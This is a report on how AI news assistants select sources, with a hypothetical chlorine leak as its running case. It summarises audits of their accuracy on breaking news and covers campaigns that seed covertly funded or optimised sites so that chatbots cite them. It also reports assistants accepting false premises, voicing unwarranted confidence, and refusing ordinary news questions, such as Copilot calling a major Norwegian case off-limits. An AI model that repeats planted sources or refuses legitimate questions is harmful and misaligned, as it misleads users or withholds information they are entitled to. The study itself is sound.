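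Suppose the water company secretly funds a site called the *Harwick Courier* before the vote on public ownership. The site runs 20 accurate articles about the price and none about the profit. An assistant that relies on the site will pass any test for false claims, but its users won't know that the company chose the facts. Demos's categories separate these two problems quite well. The 16.6% mostly concerns claims that a model should have challenged, and the 30.9% concerns a source whose background the model should have mentioned.

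Assistants can't always disclose who owns a site. NPR's reporters couldn't identify the *Beacon*'s operators, so ChatGPT could hardly have named them, but it could have detected that every article promoted the same candidate. In Alaska, ownership information was available. According to Novaknown, the *Juneau Independent*, a real local outlet, reported on 7 August that American Independent Media was behind the *Alaska Independent* and the Republican-aligned One Nation was behind the *Alaska Navigator*. By the time NewsGuard published its audit seven weeks later, an assistant that also looked up its sources could have told users who was behind both sites.

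Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers about false claims once the articles enter the training data. But more fact-checks won't help with the *Courier*, because there is no false claim to check. Local reporting on who owns what would help, as would a label like NewsGuard's. However, a label in a paid browser extension reaches only subscribers and appears after the assistant has already chosen its sources.

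### Ordinary optimisation

Most people who write for assistants are doing marketing rather than propaganda. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) makes material more likely to appear in AI answers, as search engine optimisation does for search results. Miller counts more than 50 companies in the field and cites a forecast that the market will grow from about $1 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion by 2034. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* reports that GEO tools sell openly in China for about $520 to $4,765 per three months. It also describes a provider with over 200 clients that guarantees a place in the top three on any AI platform, although it can't deliver this to more than three clients for the same question.

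Some of this work helps users. If Harwick's council publishes its evacuation map in a form that assistants can read, more people will find the right road. A company that puts accurate prices on an accessible page is also supplying an information subsidy, and a user who sees the company's name next to the prices can take the source into account.

Campaigns have the same incentive. International Business Times' *AI Users Are Asking Chatbots Who Deserves Their Vote* (2026) reports that candidates and consultants are trying to influence the answers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to do this, but that posing as a news outlet crosses into deception. By that standard, candidates can tailor their own websites to assistants, but the *Kalamazoo Beacon* is deceptive even if everything in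 it is true.

Governments also pay for such material. Novak (2026), in *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*, describes anonymous pro-Israel articles published in the hope that ChatGPT and Claude will use them. Some of the money comes from a campaign on which Israel has reportedly spent $1 billion worldwide since 2023. The group responsible says it doesn't hide who is accountable for the material, but a user who sees only a sentence and a link in an answer won't learn who paid for it.

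Gandy's main concern was that subsidies favour whoever can afford them, and disclosure doesn't fix that. If the water company and the campaign for public ownership both hire optimisers before the Harwick vote, their efforts may roughly cancel out. The residents who heard the siren 50 minutes late have no budget, so their account could drop out of the ten results even though nobody tried to suppress it.

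## Selection in breaking news, before the facts are settled

People in Harwick need answers most on the night of the leak, when hardly any of the 200 articles exist yet. Breaking news covers events that reporters are still investigating. An assistant has few reports to select from, many of them are copied from one another, and outlets will later correct some of them. The event is also newer than the model's training text, so that text provides little to check the reports against.

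Some new facts are final immediately, such as a football result, while others, such as an earthquake's death toll, can change for weeks. An assistant can be excellent at finding this morning's news and still repeat a false report from the first hour. Most audits test how well assistants find new facts, but very few test what they do while those facts are changing.

### Four faults that look alike

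A user who gets a wrong answer about last night's news usually can't tell what caused the error.

| Fault | What happens | In an answer about Harwick |
|---|---|---|
| Stale knowledge | The model relies on its training text, although the world has changed | It names a chief executive who left in the spring |
| Failed retrieval | The search finds nothing useful, or a page about something else | It describes a smaller leak at the same works in 2019 |
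| Trust in an early false report | The search finds the right event, but the page is wrong | It says that two workers died, when nobody did |
| Unwarranted confidence | The answer sounds surer than the evidence allows | It blames a valve before anyone has inspected it |

Searching the web is a good way to correct outdated knowledge, but more searching can increase an assistant's misplaced trust in a false report by turning up more copies of it. An assistant can be overconfident while making any of the other errors, or even when its answer is correct, as when it was right about the valve failure only by luck.

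In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle in late May that Francis was pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot made the same mistake for the Dutch broadcaster NOS, even though its answer also gave the date of Francis's death. Copilot had the new fact but didn't use it to replace the old one, so more searching wouldn't have helped. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006.

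### From the first hour to the next evening

Suppose a leak in Harwick starts at 22:00 and a siren sounds at 22:50. The right answer to "what's happening in Harwick?" changes through the night.

| Time | What people have published | A right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 22:30 | Posts by residents about a smell of bleach | There are no confirmed reports yet. Several residents describe a smell of bleach. Check the fire service's page if you are nearby. |
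| 23:15 | The fire service confirms a chlorine leak and orders people out of certain streets. The local paper quotes an unnamed bystander who says two workers are dead, and eight sites repeat it. | The fire service is evacuating these streets because of a chlorine leak. As of 23:15 it has not confirmed any casualties or given a cause. |
| 07:00 | The hospital says three workers are injured and nobody has died. The paper and two of the eight sites correct their stories. | Three workers are injured and 900 people have left their homes. Early reports of two deaths were wrong. The cause is still unknown. |
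| 20:00 | 200 articles, with the company's statement about the valve, the time of the siren and the earlier fine | The company says a valve failed. The siren sounded 50 minutes after the leak began, and the operator had paid a fine over the same valve a year before. |

At 23:15 nine sites report that two workers are dead, but eight of them copied the ninth, which relied on a bystander's account. Suppose such accounts are true 70% of the time and the assistant has no other evidence either way. The odds that the report is true are then seven to three. Nine independent accounts would raise them to about 2,000 to one, since (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁹ is roughly 2,050.

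Counting pages would also give the wrong answer the next morning. Six sites still report two deaths, while only the hospital, the paper and the two corrected sites say nobody died. The assistant has to notice that the hospital was in a position to know and that its statement is more recent.

An assistant could have found the fine in a regulator's archive at 23:15, when it would have been one of the most reliable facts available. But mentioning it then would have suggested a cause that nobody had established.

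### Questions about the same day's news

The best evidence on how well chatbots find new facts is a study of them as news intermediaries, published by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues in May 2026. Each day from 9 to 22 February, the researchers collected articles from six BBC news services and had Gemini 3 Flash write multiple-choice questions about details such as a figure, a quotation or a place. Six models with web search turned on answered all 2,100 five-option questions. For a smaller test, the researchers changed a detail in English questions to make the premise false.

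| Model | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct on false premises | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The ordinary scores are impressive for events only hours old, but the five answer options raised them. On one day in April, the researchers asked questions with and without the options, and accuracy was 87% with them and about 70% without. People who ask an assistant about the news don't supply possible answers, so the lower figure is closer to everyday use.

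When the search tool was turned off, the models' accuracy on questions from the BBC's US and Canada service fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Guessing would give 20%. So background knowledge and elimination were enough to answer about half of the questions, even though the events were newer than the training text.

Language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 39% of them, the search had found nothing relevant enough, and in 33% it had found a source on the same subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the tested models used English sources and answered 10–12%. In another 8%, the model had followed its own reasoning or earlier beliefs over the evidence it found. Outdated information and confused dates caused only 2% of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues think the true share is higher, because such mistakes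 often appear as a difference between sources.

The answer key treats the BBC's article as the truth, so none of the eight categories covers errors in the source itself. If the BBC reported three injuries in the morning and the hospital announced a fourth at noon, an assistant that said four would lose the point. The study measures retrieval of new facts very well, but it can't measure whether assistants trust early reports that turn out to be false.

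The questions with false premises are closer to the confusion of a breaking story. One was about the make-up of a group of six avalanche survivors, but the article had described the nine people who died. The right choice was a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". Claude noticed 78% of the false premises in its reasoning but chose correctly only 46% of the time, so its scores probably understate how well it would do in conversation, where it could explain the mistake. The answer format explains less of GPT-5's trouble, since it accepted 64% of the false premises. These results come from 100 English questions per model over four days, and the researchers call them suggestive.

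### The same question on different days

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff then marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. One of the five criteria was timeliness, meaning whether an answer was current and whether it allowed for the possibility that the model's information was out of date.

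The models answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic topics. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. Most of the questions concerned public services and policy, so the errors resemble the pope example more than the false deaths in Harwick.

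Repeating a question matters because an assistant's answer can change even when the facts have not. If an assistant is wrong on two days out of ten, a researcher who tests it once has an 80% chance of recording no error.

In another test, published in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after the charity had written about them. Multiple models gave misinformation at both stages. An assistant that repeats a falsehood before anyone has checked it may have had no accurate source to find. Repeating it after a fact-check exists is harder to excuse, although a search engine may not have indexed the fact-check yet or may rank it below the claim.

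NewsGuard's monthly audits in 2025 also suggest that chatbots fail more often when news is breaking. In June, 11 models failed on 40% of prompts about false claims, during a run of breaking stories in which reliable information was scarce or late (NewsGuard, 2025). July's rate was lower, and NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests this may be because there were fewer fast-moving events, though comparing two months with different claims can't prove that. NewsGuard also thought the chatbots were treating the repetition of a claim as a sign of consensus, much as the models in Schuster's experiment did.

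### What 271 journalists found

The EBU's study, published in October 2025, is older but had far more human markers. Between 24 May and 10 June, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences' searches, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and in each prompt the broadcaster asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible. 271 journalists marked about 3,000 answers in 14 languages without knowing which assistant had written them.

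The EBU reports that 45% of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Across shared and additional questions, the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113, or 0.5%.

Assistants did worse on questions about changing stories. 47% of answers to "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had happened two months earlier. Myanmar's military government announced 144 deaths on the first day and more than 3,000 within weeks, and the articles with the early totals were still online. An assistant that took a total from one of them without its date would mislead its user, even though the article wasn't false when it was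 published. Yle's journalists noticed that assistants often combined articles from different times into a single misleading account.

The study probably understates the problem with breaking news. The broadcasters had to agree on questions well in advance, so few stories were still developing when the assistants answered. Many broadcasters also lifted their blocks on AI crawlers for the test, so the assistants could read pages they normally can't. But the instruction to use a particular broadcaster may have caused some errors. ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia page about Yle in its wrong answer about the pope.

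The BBC had run a similar study six months earlier, using answers from December 2024. DW, the German international broadcaster, reports that almost a fifth of the answers citing BBC content in that round had introduced factual errors. The EBU compared the BBC's own results from the two rounds:

| Answers with a significant issue | December 2024 | May and June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
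| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the overall fall is too large to be due to chance, but the fall in accuracy problems could be. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones. If paid versions are better, the real improvement was larger than the table suggests. But the second round had fewer developing stories, which would make it easier.

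Paid chatbots may not be more reliable than free ones. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism in which two paid chatbots answered more queries correctly than their free versions but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined less often. The Tow Center gave eight search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Over 60% of the answers were wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer.

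That test is now mainly of historical interest, since it ran each query once on products that have changed a great deal. But Columbia Journalism Review reports that the chatbots sometimes cited copies republished on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the original articles. This still matters for breaking news, because an assistant that cites a copy will keep repeating an error that the newspaper has corrected only on its own page.

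### Why the error rates can't be compared

Side by side, these figures seem to describe products of very different quality. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* adds another figure from the company's test of political and other news questions, in which about 30% of answers contained at least one factual error.

| Test | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | The wrong choice from five options | 12% |
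| Suzgun and colleagues, April 2026 | A wrong answer without options | About 30% |
| Forum AI, 2026 | At least one false claim in an answer | About 30% |
| NewsGuard, June 2025 | Repeating a false claim, or not answering | 40% |
| EBU, May and June 2025 | At least one significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Columbia Journalism Review, February 2025 | Misidentifying an article from an excerpt | Over 60% |

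Answer length may explain some of the spread in error rates. Grok was wrong on 5% of Suzgun's ordinary questions but made an error in 43% of its NewsBench answers. Each of Suzgun's questions required one fact, while NewsBench counts an answer as wrong if any of its claims is false. Grok could therefore have been about equally accurate per fact in both tests.

OpenAI's results can't be reconciled this way. GPT-5 was the least accurate of the five frontier models in Suzgun's test, with 15% of its answers wrong, but GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of the four in NewsBench, with errors in 9% of its much longer answers. The newer model may be better. The questions could also explain the difference, because Suzgun's came from the BBC. The BBC restricts AI crawlers, and OpenAI's models almost never cited it.

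The choice of questions can change a result more than the choice of assistant. In the EBU's data, the share of answers with significant issues other than sourcing ranged from 9% to 48% depending on the question. False premises had a still larger effect in Suzgun's test, where GPT-5's score fell from respectable to barely above chance. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the company's leading and malign prompts as "a feature, not a bug", since some users do have an agenda. That's a fair reason to include such prompts, but the average then depends on how many the researcher chose.

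Missing links can reverse a ranking. Gemini had the worst overall result in the EBU study, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants. Most of these were sourcing issues, which include giving no direct link, and they affected 72% of Gemini's answers. On the separate question of factual accuracy, Gemini did best:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant issue with factual accuracy |
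|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% |

These accuracy figures leave out misquotation, where Gemini did worst. With misquotation included, all four assistants fall between 18% and 22%. A missing link is a real fault in breaking news, because a user can't check when the information appeared. But someone who reads that Gemini failed three-quarters of the time will probably think it got the facts wrong.

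Many of the markers also have an interest in the result. The EBU's members want AI companies to pay for, credit and link to their work, and their own journalists did the marking. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the markers from favouring one of the four, but they could still be strict towards AI in general. After the first BBC round, The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* suggested using independent reviewers and comparing the results with how often people make similar mistakes. The second round did neither. Suzgun and colleagues have no stake in the news business, but Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions for their test and then came first on it. They estimate that writing the questions gave it an advantage of at most about one percentage point, but its lead over Grok was smaller than that.

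### What has improved and what nobody has retested

Assistants have become much better at finding recent facts. Suzgun and colleagues note that the best search-based systems scored roughly 60% on an earlier test of current news questions in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. They used different questions in their own test, but the best models scored 95% on news from the same day. Assistants have also become better at providing sources. In the BBC's part of the EBU study, only one answer lacked a direct link to a source, down from 25 in the first round. In NPR's summer 2026 test, chatbots mostly debunked recent state propaganda, although fact-checks of those stories already existed.

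The EBU's 45% figure is old, but people still cite it as current. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) quoted it in July, more than a year after the assistants gave the answers it is based on. In its original announcement, EBU (2025) said it was seeking ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Until someone repeats the study, nobody can say how much the figure has changed.

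The larger gap is that none of the audits above follows a single event hour by hour and marks each answer against what was known at the time. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* warns that most of the claims in a study of 15 models were older than the test, so results on breaking news could be worse. Researchers could fill this gap by asking ten assistants about the same 50 events every hour for a day and saving the search results with the answers. They could then measure how long each assistant kept repeating a false report after the original outlet corrected it.

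### Whether to answer at all

At 23:15 in Harwick, an assistant could decline to discuss the leak until the facts are settled. Some assistants have taken this approach to whole subjects. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that Google's Gemini often declined to answer questions about the 2024 British election, while ChatGPT generally answered. Declining prevents false answers but also withholds true ones. In the EBU study, Copilot called the Frosta case "off-limits", although this criminal case against a doctor was among Norway's biggest news stories.

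Newsrooms rarely have to choose between stating an unconfirmed claim as fact and leaving it out, because they have conventions for reporting such claims. They attribute the claim to whoever made it, give the time, state what remains unconfirmed and correct the report later. Many also require two independent sources before they publish a serious claim as fact.

The two-source rule can fail if the sources aren't independent or don't know enough. In January 2011 NPR reported that the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords had died after a shooting in Tucson. It had two government sources, but neither had seen her condition firsthand. Other large news organisations repeated the report, but Giffords survived. An assistant that searched that afternoon and relied on the best-known outlets would have become more confident in the false report because several of them agreed.

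How much evidence a claim needs depends on the harm of getting it wrong. If there is a 70% chance that two workers in Harwick are dead, stating the deaths as fact makes sense only if a false report does less than 2.3 times as much harm as leaving out a true one. For the families, a false report is surely far worse than a delay. But an assistant should pass on a warning that gas is moving towards a particular street, even if it's probably wrong, and say who issued it. Leaving home needlessly wastes an evening, while staying could be fatal.

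For most other claims, a dated and attributed answer is better than silence or stating the claim as fact. "The local paper quotes a bystander who says two workers died, and the fire service hasn't confirmed this" is true whatever happened to the workers. But it still spreads the rumour, and some readers will remember the deaths but not that they were unconfirmed, so the answer for 23:15 in the table includes only that the fire service hasn't confirmed any casualties. If the user asks specifically whether anyone has died, the assistant should mention the paper's report and explain how weak it is.

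A vague caution such as "details are still emerging" isn't a useful hedge, because it could go at the top of any answer and the user can't tell from it which details to doubt. An assistant that still described the deaths as "unconfirmed" at 07:00 would also be wrong, because the hospital had ruled them out by then.

Current tests give developers little reason to train assistants to hedge well. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts a response as misinformation if it repeats a false claim "only with a caveat urging caution", and as a non-response if the model says it lacks the context to judge. These rules are reasonable for claims that fact-checkers have already disproved, but in the first hour of a breaking story, they would fail both an assistant that attributed the report of deaths and one that withheld judgement. Multiple-choice tests also encourage guessing, since a random choice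 from five options is right 20% of the time and a blank answer earns nothing. In research cited by the EBU, OpenAI blames models' reluctance to admit uncertainty on training and evaluation that reward guessing.

A newspaper can also correct the page where a mistake appeared, and readers who return to it will see the correction. A user who asked an assistant about Harwick at 23:15 may never reopen that conversation, and an assistant that answers only when asked won't contact them at 07:00 to say that nobody died. The time given in the answer is then the user's only warning that the information may have changed.
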